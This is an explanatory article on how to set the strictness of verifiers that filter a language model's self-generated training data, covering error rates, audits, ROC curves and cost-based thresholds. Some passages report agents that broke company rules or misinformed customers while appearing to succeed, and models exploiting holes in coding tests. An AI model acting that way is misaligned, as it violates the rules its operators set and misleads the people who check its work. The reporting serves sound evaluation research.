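# How to set the error trade-off of a verifier that filters self-generated training data

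## The filtering loop and its two kinds of error

A language model can train on its own outputs. It attempts many tasks, an automatic check called a verifier sorts the attempts, and the model trains on those that pass. The verifier may be a program that compares answers with an answer key, a suite of software tests, a proof checker, or another language model acting as a judge. The method saves people from writing or grading solutions by hand, but verifiers make two kinds of error. They accept some wrong outputs, which the model then learns to imitate, and they reject some correct ones, which never reach the training set. A stricter verifier usually accepts fewer wrong outputs but also fewer correct ones, so whoever runs the loop has to decide how strict to make the verifier.

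### One round, step by step

Each round begins with a set of tasks, usually with a reference answer or tests for each. The model generates several outputs per task, with enough randomness that they differ, and the verifier accepts or rejects each one. The accepted outputs go into a training set, often with a cap on the number per task so that easy tasks don't crowd out hard ones. Fine-tuning (further training) on this set makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the accepted ones. The retrained model then generates the outputs for the next round.

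The best-known early version is *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning before each answer, and kept the reasoning whenever the answer matched the key. When the model failed, *STaR* showed it the right answer and had it reason backwards. Each round of training started again from the original model, to avoid overfitting. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) scaled up the loop under the name ReST-EM. It used Google's PaLM 2 models to sample 32 solutions per competition maths problem and 64 per programming problem, and kept at most ten for each problem. It left out the backwards reasoning because, in early trials, that step produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning.

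The method is still used routinely, mostly under the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) calls it "a standard method for training LLM agents", meaning language models that act through tools. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) reports using it to train a model for agents in the physical world, between two stages of reinforcement learning and with four attempts per query.

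Training on self-generated data without a filter can make a model worse. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6 on such data with and without the filter. The model averaged 0.421 across the paper's benchmarks with the filter and only 0.205 without it, which was below its average before any of this training.

### What "correct" has to mean

Counting a verifier's errors requires a definition of a correct output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, point out that this definition is "already a choice". Suppose a model reaches the right answer through a faulty step. Accepting the solution is correct if the goal is right answers, but an error if the goal is valid reasoning. The choice also affects training, because the filtering criterion directly shapes what the model learns, as Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Rise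 of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, applied both definitions to one pool of outputs. A small reasoning model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 grade-school maths problems, about 59,784 in all. Of these, 46,836 had the right final answer, but only 30,983 also passed a program's checks on the reasoning, which recomputed the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed without explanation, and ruled out impossible values such as negative counts of people. If the goal is right answers, the stricter verifier wrongly rejected the other 15,853 solutions, but if the goal is sound reasoning, an answer-only verifier would have wrongly accepted them.

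Zhang calls the disputed solutions "lucky guesses", which is probably too harsh for many of them. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 237 solutions by three frontier models to very hard physics questions, using physicists and a debate between language models to find the first false step in each. The final answer was right in 154 solutions, and 24 of those contained a false step. In 22 of the 24, the argument did not depend on that step, because the model had repaired it or abandoned that line of thought, or because it was a side remark or a numerical slip that left the answer unchanged. In the other two, the supporting argument failed. An answer-only verifier therefore made no false acceptances on these solutions if only the answer has to be right, two if the supporting argument must also hold, and 24 if every step must be correct. The problems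 and models differ from Zhang's, so the proportions don't transfer, but a flawed step is weak evidence of a guess.

Stricter definitions are also harder to apply. For the solutions that both had labelled, the physicists and the debating models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 79.3% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error.

An agent can also complete its task by doing something it should not have done. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used a language model as a judge to re-examine successes on τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark. Across three models and two domains, between 27% and 78% of the reported successes concealed a violation, such as breaking the company's policy or misinforming the customer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, built 97 office scenarios in which the agent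 can fully reach its goal only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that still lacks a second signature. In these scenarios, a verifier that checks only the goal would reject every agent that stopped and reported back, as the rule required, and every output it accepted would be a violation. The scenarios are extreme by design, but when the test set-up pushed agents to finish, twelve open models broke rules stated in internal documents in 43.6% of runs on average.

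Developers often define a correct output with a list of conditions. An output from *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a weather-reporting agent, must earn full credit for its answer, include a recorded call to the required tool and have a valid format. The recipe in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) adds limits on what the agent says aloud before it finishes, and 221 of 1,320 outputs survived the first round. A condition can be part of the verifier without being part of the definition of "correct". If a developer does not care about the format, for example, the verifier makes an error each time it rejects a good answer for a misplaced bracket.

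Even with a settled definition of correctness, a verifier's errors have to be measured against a reference, such as an answer key or a test suite, and the reference can itself be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed closely to be wrong or physically defective. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) audited programs that one test suite accepted and a stricter suite rejected. It confirmed only about half of them as wrong, partly because the stricter suite also had defective tests.

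### Four outcomes and six rates

Once "correct" is defined, every verdict falls into one of four cells. The numbers here come from an invented example in which a model produces 1,000 outputs, 200 of them correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct outputs and rejects 90% of the wrong ones.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 180 (true acceptances) | 20 (false rejections) | 200 |
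| Wrong output | 80 (false acceptances) | 720 (true rejections) | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Six quantities summarise the table.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | share of all outputs that are correct before filtering | 200 / 1,000 = 0.20 |
| True acceptance rate, T (also recall or sensitivity) | share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts | 180 / 200 = 0.90 |
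| False acceptance rate, F | share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts | 80 / 800 = 0.10 |
| Precision, π | share of accepted outputs that are correct: pT / (pT + (1 − p)F) | 180 / 260 = 0.69 |
| Yield | share of all outputs that the verifier accepts: pT + (1 − p)F | 260 / 1,000 = 0.26 |
| Youden index, J | T − F | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |

The false rejection rate is 1 − T, here 0.10.

This verifier is right nine times out of ten on both kinds of output, yet 31% of the resulting training set is wrong because wrong outputs outnumber correct ones four to one before filtering. With the same T and F, precision would be 90% if half of the outputs were correct, and about 16% if only one in fifty were. Precision therefore depends on the model and the tasks as well as on the verifier. A base rate of 20% is not unusual. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started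 from a programming model that solved 20.4% of its held-out problems at the first attempt.

The Youden index, J, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect samples at the same rate. Zhou and colleagues report a check that scores close to 0. Their model wrote 888 small video-game projects, and a lenient check that only opened and closed each project accepted 887. Only 73 launched without errors. If "correct" means launching without errors, the lenient check has a T of 1 and an F of 814/815, so J is about 0.001. Its precision is 8%, the same as the base rate.

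A middling J says little about which way a verifier errs. Gupta and Joshi report one reward model (a model trained to score answers) with an F of 2.0% and a false rejection rate of 39.2%, and one language-model judge with 33.6% and 16.2%. The Youden indices are fairly close, 0.59 and 0.50. At a base rate of 20%, though, the reward model's accepted set would be 88% correct and the judge's 38%. (The two measurements come from different test sets, so this isn't a ranking of the two verifiers.)

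### The threshold and the ROC curve

Many verifiers first produce a score, such as the share of tests a program passes or a judge's estimate of the chance that an answer is right, and accept the output if its score is at or above a threshold. Zhou and colleagues tried several thresholds on programming problems, counting a program as correct only if it passed every test. Accepting programs that passed at least a quarter of the tests gave a precision of 0.44, and requiring at least half raised it to 0.58.

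Raising the threshold can only remove outputs from the accepted set, so neither T nor F can rise. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots T against F as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. It starts at (0, 0), where the verifier accepts nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it accepts everything. A verifier that guesses at random follows the diagonal between these points, and J is the height of a point above that diagonal. A good verifier's curve climbs steeply at first, as the verifier accepts many correct outputs and few wrong ones, and flattens later.

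In signal detection theory, how far the ROC curve bows away from the diagonal measures how well the verifier tells right from wrong. Changing the threshold only moves the verifier along that curve, so a developer who is unhappy with every point on it needs a better verifier.

Suppose the verifier in the example outputs a score, and the 90%/10% setting is the most lenient of three hypothetical settings.

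| Setting | T | F | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision | Yield | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.10 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 26.0% | 0.80 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.02 | 140 | 16 | 90% | 15.6% | 0.68 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.01 | 100 | 8 | 93% | 10.8% | 0.49 |

Moving from the lenient setting to the medium one loses 40 correct outputs and keeps out 64 wrong ones, or about 0.6 correct outputs lost for each wrong one kept out. Moving from medium to strict loses another 40 correct outputs but keeps out only 8 wrong ones, or five lost for each one kept out. J is highest at the lenient setting and precision is highest at the strict one, but neither measures what an error does to the model. The rates alone cannot determine where to stop, because that depends on how many correct outputs it is worth losing to keep out one wrong one.

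A developer who wants 1,000 accepted outputs has to generate about 3,800 at the lenient setting and about 9,300 at the strict one, so rejecting correct outputs increases the computing time needed. If the rejected correct outputs resemble the ones that remain, the extra computing time may be nearly the only loss. If they were the only correct outputs for a hard task, more sampling may not replace them. Setting a threshold that accounts for these losses requires a formula that also includes the base rate.

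### Filter or reward

How much a verifier error harms training also depends on what training does with rejected outputs. The loop described so far leaves them out of the training set. Zelikman and colleagues write the training signal as a sum over outputs, each multiplied by 1 if the answer is right and by 0 if it is wrong, so a rejected output contributes nothing. But when the verifier rejects every attempt at a task, the task drops out of the training data, and Zelikman and colleagues found that the loop eventually stopped solving new problems for this reason.

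Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's verdict as a reward instead of a filter. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model produces a group of outputs for one task, the verifier scores each output 1 or 0, and the method subtracts the group's average from each score. If the verifier accepts two outputs in a group of eight, the average is 0.25, so before a final rescaling each accepted output gets +0.75 and each rejected one gets −0.25. A false acceptance teaches the model to imitate a wrong output in both filtering and reinforcement learning. A false rejection only withholds a good example in filtering, but in reinforcement learning it trains the model away from a correct output, because rejected outputs get negative values.

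## Measuring a verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs

To choose a threshold, a developer has to measure T and F on outputs from the model being trained. This requires an audit, in which a more trusted check labels a sample of outputs that the verifier has already judged. The trusted check might be a pair of expert readers, a much larger test suite, or a strong model that can see a reference solution. It costs too much to run on every output, so it can't replace the verifier. Counting the wrong outputs among only those the verifier accepted gives the precision of the training set, but neither T nor F.

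### Why an audit has to include rejected outputs

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explains it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml. The biopsy shows whether there is cancer, so researchers know little about how many men below the threshold have a cancer that the blood test missed. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, calculating error rates only from patients who had the definitive test overestimates sensitivity (T) and underestimates specificity (1 − F). *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found this bias in 54% of them.

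The problem is most extreme when an auditor labels only accepted outputs. The verifier accepted every output the auditor labels, whether correct or wrong, so the measured T and F are both 100%.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an audit of the scripts that score OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer. People reviewed every run that the scripts had passed and found no false acceptances. Two annotators also looked for successful runs that the scripts had failed, which a review of passed runs alone would have missed. For an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, one annotator found 37 such runs and the other found 35, with 34 in common. In one case the task description was ambiguous, and the agent added a column at position D while the script checked only column C.

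The same trusted check should label both the outputs the verifier accepted and those it rejected. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that when two groups of patients get different reference tests, the resulting bias can go in either direction. An audit has the same problem if people check the accepted outputs and a language model checks the rejected ones.

### The audit step by step

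1. Generate fresh outputs with the current model on the training tasks, and record the verifier's verdict on each.
2. Draw a random sample from the accepted outputs and another from the rejected ones, within each band of task difficulty.
3. Label both samples with the same trusted check, without showing the labeller the verdicts.
4. Weight each labelled output by the number of outputs it stands for, and compute T and F.
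5. Put a confidence interval on each rate, and report the rates for each difficulty band as well as overall.

The weighting in step 4 corrects for the way the auditor drew the samples. Let y be the yield, a the share of the accepted sample that is correct, and b the share of the rejected sample that is correct. Then

T = ya / (ya + (1 − y)b)

F = y(1 − a) / (y(1 − a) + (1 − y)(1 − b))

Suppose the verifier from the earlier example has judged 10,000 outputs, accepting 2,600 and rejecting 7,400. The auditor labels 200 from each pile, so each labelled acceptance stands for 13 outputs and each labelled rejection for 37. If 138 of the sampled acceptances and 5 of the sampled rejections are correct, the verifier accepted an estimated 138 × 13 = 1,794 correct outputs and rejected an estimated 5 × 37 = 185. T is then 1,794 / 1,979, or 91%, and the same arithmetic on the wrong outputs gives an F of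 10%. Without these weights, the 400 labels would give a T of 97% and an F of 24%.

The estimate of T depends heavily on those five rejected outputs. A 95% interval for 5 out of 200 runs from 0.8% to 5.7%, and that uncertainty alone puts T anywhere from 81% to 97%. The PSA study examined this weakness in the standard medical correction, proposed by Begg and Greenes, which also works by reweighting and is inadequate when there are few false negatives. Labelling more rejected outputs would reduce the uncertainty. If the auditor labelled 1,000 and found 27 correct, the range for T would narrow to about 86% to 93%.

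Hiding the verdicts in step 3 matters because annotators may change their judgements when they see them. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged agents' runs twice, before and after seeing the verifier's reasoning. They reversed 16.6% of their judgements about whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure, after the verifier had pointed out a failure they had missed. The second look probably improved the labels, but it also made the verifier appear more accurate than it had when compared with the blind labels. An audit can use both stages if it reports their results separately.

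Language models can do some of the labelling. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two models from different companies independently labelled 150 runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two groups of people then labelled all 74 runs on which the models disagreed, plus a random sample of 30 on which they agreed. The second sample matters because two models can agree on a wrong label. The labellers could also mark a task as broken or the evidence as unclear, so that neither counted as a failure by the agent.

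Difficulty bands are needed because false rejections tend to concentrate on hard tasks, and an overall T can hide them. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defined difficulty as the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over 15 models with 64 attempts each, and split the problems into four equal groups. A developer can do the same with the training model's own attempts, as long as the trusted check decides which ones succeeded. If the verifier under audit decides, a task will look hard simply because the verifier rejects its correct solutions.

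### How many labels an audit needs

If an audit finds no errors in n independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. With 300 cases the limit is about 1%, because a verifier with a true error rate of 1% would make no errors in 300 cases with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

| What the audit should establish | Labelled cases needed |
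|---|---|
| Error rate below 5%, if no errors turn up | 59 |
| Error rate below 1%, if no errors turn up | 299 |
| Error rate below 0.1%, if no errors turn up | 2,995 |
| An error rate near 10%, to within 5 percentage points | 139 |
| An error rate near 10%, to within 2 points | 865 |
| An error rate near 30%, to within 5 points | 323 |
| An error rate near 30%, to within 2 points | 2,017 |

Bounding F at 1% takes about 300 wrong outputs, and bounding the false rejection rate at 1% takes about 300 correct ones. Finding no errors in 300 accepted outputs instead shows that precision is at least 99%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that with simple random sampling, the number of correct and wrong outputs in the sample depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 20%, an auditor has to label about 1,500 random outputs to get 300 correct ones, and at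 2%, about 15,000. The table doesn't apply directly to weighted estimates like the T of 91% above, because their intervals depend on the counts in both samples.

Several outputs for the same task are not independent cases either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found an intraclass correlation of 0.53 among verifier failures on eight outputs for the same prompt, though the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it. By the usual formula for clustered samples, eight outputs with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. An auditor can sample one output per task or compute the confidence interval by resampling whole tasks.

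Published audits are often small. *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates training data for agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports that its verifier agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs, with a 95% interval of 79.0% to 92.2%. This agreement rate doesn't separate the 13 disagreements into false acceptances and false rejections, which would affect training differently.

### Measured rates by type of verifier

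Gupta and Joshi's survey collects error rates for the main types of verifier. Each type usually errs in one direction, but the rates don't all measure the same thing.

Programs that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 problems from each of four maths training sets and had GPT-4o label 8,000 answers by several models. GPT-4o's labels agreed almost perfectly with people's on 1,000 examples. On answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, all three matchers tested had a precision of at least 0.99. Average recall (T) was 0.86 for a matcher that mainly compares strings, and 0.92 and 0.93 for two that can parse mathematical notation. The matchers rejected 45°, for example, where the key had π/4. On general science questions, whose answers are less uniform, recall was only 0.35 to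 0.58.

High precision doesn't always mean a very low F. If 80% of outputs are correct, a matcher with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.88 accepts about 3.6% of the wrong ones. If only 20% are correct, the same precision and recall give an F of about 0.2%.

*TinyV* (2025), also cited in the survey, found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. This share is b in the formulas above. The false rejection rate can be much lower or higher, depending on how many correct answers the matcher accepted.

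A matcher's error rates depend on its settings as well as its type. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. In the same audit, one matcher accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. A developer therefore has to audit the exact configuration that will run in the training loop.

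Test suites for code tend to err the other way, because a wrong program can pass if no test covers its fault. MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, originally had about three tests per task. According to Gupta and Joshi, these tests accept 15.3% of the programs that a far larger suite rejects, although, as the previous section noted, only about half of such programs turn out to be wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used an automated attacker to search for holes in the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and found a wrong patch that passed on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure is the share of tasks with a hole that an attacker can find, and F on ordinary outputs may be far lower. It still matters because training can push a model towards such holes.

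Tests that language models write are an exception, since many of them reject correct code. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the reference patch. Rajan also cites a study in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

Language models acting as judges are usually said to lean towards accepting. The survey's evidence includes a test by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, where the judge from the previous section had a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false-rejection rate of 16.2%. A rule-based matcher in the same study had rates of 0% and 10.4%. The survey's main counterexample is AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model from the previous section, which mostly errs by rejecting. But researchers made the wrong answers in that test by corrupting correct ones,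 and such errors may be easier to spot than a model's own.

*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is a real concern. It tested how well recent models check scientific claims against evidence. On standard test claims, where the false ones have one conspicuous element altered, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 19.8% of true claims about clinical trials and wrongly accepted 5.9% of false ones. When the flaw was in a less prominent part of the claim, false acceptances rose to 11.3%. For Gemini 3.0 Flash on claims about charts, they rose from 12.7% to 39.4%. Instructions to be stricter or more lenient moved Gemini along a single ROC curve, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lay on the same curve. Changing the wording of a judge's prompt can therefore have the same effect as changing a threshold, so the audit has to use the final prompt.

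### Judges of agents' work

Verifiers often make errors when the output is a long series of actions. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The most precise language-model judge had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so about 30% of a training set filtered by that judge would be failed runs. The expert labels are also uncertain. A second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of the runs that both labelled. When Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the experts had labelled successful, they counted 8 as failures under their own guidelines.

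*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that a judge of software patches had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.65 when measured against a human consensus. Of the judge's 22 false acceptances, 14 were on patches that the human raters had disagreed about. Its precision was 0.80 on patches where the raters had been unanimous.

Rosset and colleagues report both error rates for three judges of web agents, on 140 runs labelled by in-house experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. They also ran the two older judges with newer language models. The Youden indices here are calculated from their error rates.

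| Judge and underlying model | In-house: F | In-house: 1 − T | In-house: J | Outside: F | Outside: 1 − T | Outside: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.46 | 28% | 18% | 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.45 | 40% | 12% | 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.36 | 26% | 29% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.67 | 8% | 31% | 0.61 |

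Changing the model inside WebJudge to GPT-5.2 made the judge stricter. False acceptances fell, but false rejections rose by more, so J fell on both sets of runs. WebVoyager also became stricter with the newer model, but it improved overall. Together with the results on scientific claims, this suggests that the bias towards accepting may be partly a trait of older models, and that a developer can't tell from the type of verifier whether it will err towards accepting or rejecting.

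Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier scores each screenshot against each criterion of a task-specific rubric. Its F of 1% is less certain than it looks, because the reported accuracy and error rates imply that only about 59 of the 140 in-house runs were failures. Even with no errors on 59 cases, the upper limit on F would be 5%.

### Why measured rates go stale

An audit measures the verifier's errors on one model's outputs, so its results may not hold after training changes that model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues had each of 15 models judge solutions by all 15, without access to the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its F rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Weak models tend to make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models more often make an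 early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Recognition of correct solutions stayed high and improved slightly as the generators got stronger.

The study used different models rather than successive rounds of one model, so it shows only what could happen in a loop. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) comes closer because it examines successive public versions of coding agents. Three language-model judges assessed patches by 35 agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with the benchmark's own tests as the reference. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches from more capable agents, even when Li compared patches for the same task. A follow-up on eight configurations of another agent found the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between capability and false acceptance.

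Using old error rates can be worse than using none. If T and F are known, a developer can estimate the base rate from the yield, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for evaluations:

p = (yield − F) / (T − F)

Suppose the old model's audit gave T = 0.90 and F = 0.10. The new model gets 50% of outputs right, but its errors are subtler and F is now 0.30. The verifier accepts 60% of the outputs, which overstates the success rate by 10 points. Correcting with the old rates gives (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 62.5%, which overstates it by 12.5 points. The correction divides the error from the change in F by the old J, so the resulting error is larger when the verifier is weak. For pairs of agent versions, Li found that correcting with the old version's rates raised the error in the estimated difference from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Small audits also make the correction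 unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its own diagnostics would not detect a mismatch between the audited outputs and the new ones.

Some developers keep a fixed set of labelled outputs and rerun the judge on it from time to time. Li points out that this shows whether the judge has changed, but not how it handles outputs outside the set.

Answer matchers also drift, but towards rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that the matchers' recall fell as the answering model got stronger, because only the stronger models solved the problems whose complex answers the matchers misread.

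Test suites may be more stable, at least over short training runs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used the original MBPP tests as the reward for three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The share of false acceptances stayed level from the first steps through step 400. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before training, and training apparently didn't teach them new ones. An audit of 16 outputs per task before training predicted well which tasks would produce the false acceptances (rank correlation 0.80). Larger models or longer training could behave differently. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

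### Judging one's own outputs, and verifier gain

Precision can rise while filtering becomes less useful, if the verifier accepts more incorrect outputs as the model improves. Suppose a verifier always accepts 90% of correct outputs (T = 0.90), but the share of incorrect outputs it accepts (F) rises from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model's base rate of correct outputs rises from 30% to 60%. Precision rises from 55% to 62%, but the gain over the base rate falls from 25 percentage points to 2.

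Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this difference the verifier gain: precision minus the accuracy of the model that wrote the solutions, or π − p. Substituting the definitions from the previous section gives

π − p = p(1 − p)J / yield

The verifier gain is zero when J is zero, and it is small when nearly all outputs are already correct. In a test of the measure, 12 models solved problems and the same 12 judged the solutions, in all 144 pairings. Each solver could try up to ten times until the judge accepted a solution. The measured improvement tracked the verifier gain, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

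The full study covered 37 models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to general knowledge. Gains were smallest when a model judged its own solutions, larger when it judged those of other models in its family, and largest when it judged those of models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems had a higher F on their own solutions and those from their family, but a slightly lower F on solutions from other families. This seems to be partly because a model accepted another model's wrong answers more often when the two models' solutions were more alike, by a numerical measure of their text.

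Lu, Teehan and colleagues suggest another reason why strong reasoning models gain so little from judging themselves: they have already checked their work while solving the problem, so the remaining errors are the ones this checking missed. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

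Using a judge from another model family is therefore usually a better default than having the model judge its own outputs, especially in maths and logic, where the gains were larger than on questions of factual recall. Verifier gain is a good way to compare candidate judges, but it doesn't count the correct outputs that a judge rejects. The strict setting has the highest gain of the three hypothetical settings in the previous section, even though it discards half of the correct outputs.

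## Setting the threshold from base rates and costs

An audit gives T and F at each possible threshold, and the developer must then choose a threshold. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, has a formula for this choice. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains that the best threshold for a diagnosis depends on how common the condition is and the cost of each kind of error.

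In their mammogram example, a radiologist who follows up every woman whose probability of cancer is above 5% might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might catch 95 and alarm 50. Choosing between the thresholds means weighing the extra cancers found against the extra false alarms.

### The cost rule

Let C_FA be the cost of accepting a wrong output instead of rejecting it, and C_FR the cost of rejecting a correct output instead of accepting it. The units don't matter, because only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold.

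Now take all the outputs whose score is close to some value x. Let f_c(x) be the density of that score among correct outputs (how common it is), and f_w(x) its density among wrong ones. Accepting this group costs an amount proportional to (1 − p) × f_w(x) × C_FA, because the wrong outputs get in. Rejecting it costs an amount proportional to p × f_c(x) × C_FR, because the correct ones are lost. Accepting is the better choice when it costs no more than rejecting, which is when

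f_c(x) / f_w(x) ≥ β, where β = ((1 − p) / p) × (C_FA / C_FR)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the score is among correct outputs as among wrong ones. β is the minimum ratio needed to accept an output. It rises when correct outputs are rare and when false acceptances do a lot of harm. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* derives the same rule from a table of four payoffs and traces this kind of ideal decision-maker back to Green and Swets's 1966 textbook.

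If the likelihood ratio always rises with the score, the rule is a single threshold. Otherwise, a very high score can be weaker evidence than a fairly high one, so the developer should first use the audit labels to convert scores into probabilities.

With probabilities the rule is simpler. Suppose the verifier's estimates are calibrated, so that 70% of the outputs it rates at 70% really are correct. The base rate is then already part of the estimate, and the verifier should accept an output if its probability of being correct is at least

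C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

The cutoff is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 83% if a false acceptance is five times as bad as a false rejection. By the same formula, the radiologist's 5% threshold for following up implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 2% threshold implies that it is 49 times as bad.

A verifier's calibration holds only for the base rate at which it was measured. An output with a likelihood ratio of 4 has a 50% chance of being correct at a base rate of 20%. If the score distributions for correct and incorrect outputs stay the same, that chance is 80% at a base rate of 50% and only 7.5% at a base rate of 2%.

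### A worked example

Suppose that the scores of wrong outputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, that those of correct outputs follow one with a mean of 2, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. The base rate is 0.2, so 1,000 outputs include 200 correct ones. For scores like these, Landy gives the best threshold as

threshold = d′/2 + (ln β) / d′

where d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, here 2.

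| Rule | β | Score threshold | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden (largest T − F) | 1 | 1.00 | 168 | 127 | 57% |
| Equal costs | 4 | 1.69 | 124 | 36 | 77% |
| False acceptance costs five times as much | 20 | 2.50 | 62 | 5 | 93% |

The base rate and the costs move the threshold separately. The midpoint between the two means is 1.00. The low base rate adds 0.69 to this, and the fivefold cost adds another 0.80. Landy points out that the two have opposite effects for an airport baggage screener. Bombs are rare, which favours a strict threshold for raising the alarm, but missing one is disastrous, which favours a lenient threshold. When a filter handles hard tasks and wrong training data is very harmful, both favour a strict threshold. Landy also cites evidence that people choose thresholds badly when base rates are far from 50%, which is a good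 reason to calculate the threshold instead of estimating it intuitively.

The next table shows the total cost of errors per 1,000 outputs when the threshold doesn't match the costs, counting each false rejection as 1.

| Threshold | If a false acceptance costs 0.25 | If it costs 1 | If it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden | 63 | 159 | 666 |
| Equal costs | 85 | 112 | 257 |
| Fivefold cost | 139 | 143 | 163 |
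| Accept nothing | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If a false acceptance does five times as much harm as a false rejection, both the Youden threshold and the equal-cost threshold are worse than discarding all 1,000 outputs.

Developers rarely know the cost ratio precisely (the next section covers the evidence for it), but a rough value is often good enough. If the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 5, a threshold set for a ratio of 2 gives a total cost of about 120 if the true ratio is 1 and 186 if it is 5. Those totals are 7% and 14% above the lowest possible cost for each ratio.

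Precision is an average over all accepted outputs, so it can be higher than the probability cutoff, which applies to each output individually. At the equal-cost threshold, 77% of accepted outputs are correct, but an output exactly at the threshold has only a 50% chance of being correct. An accepted set can therefore have high precision even though the outputs least likely to be correct do more harm than good.

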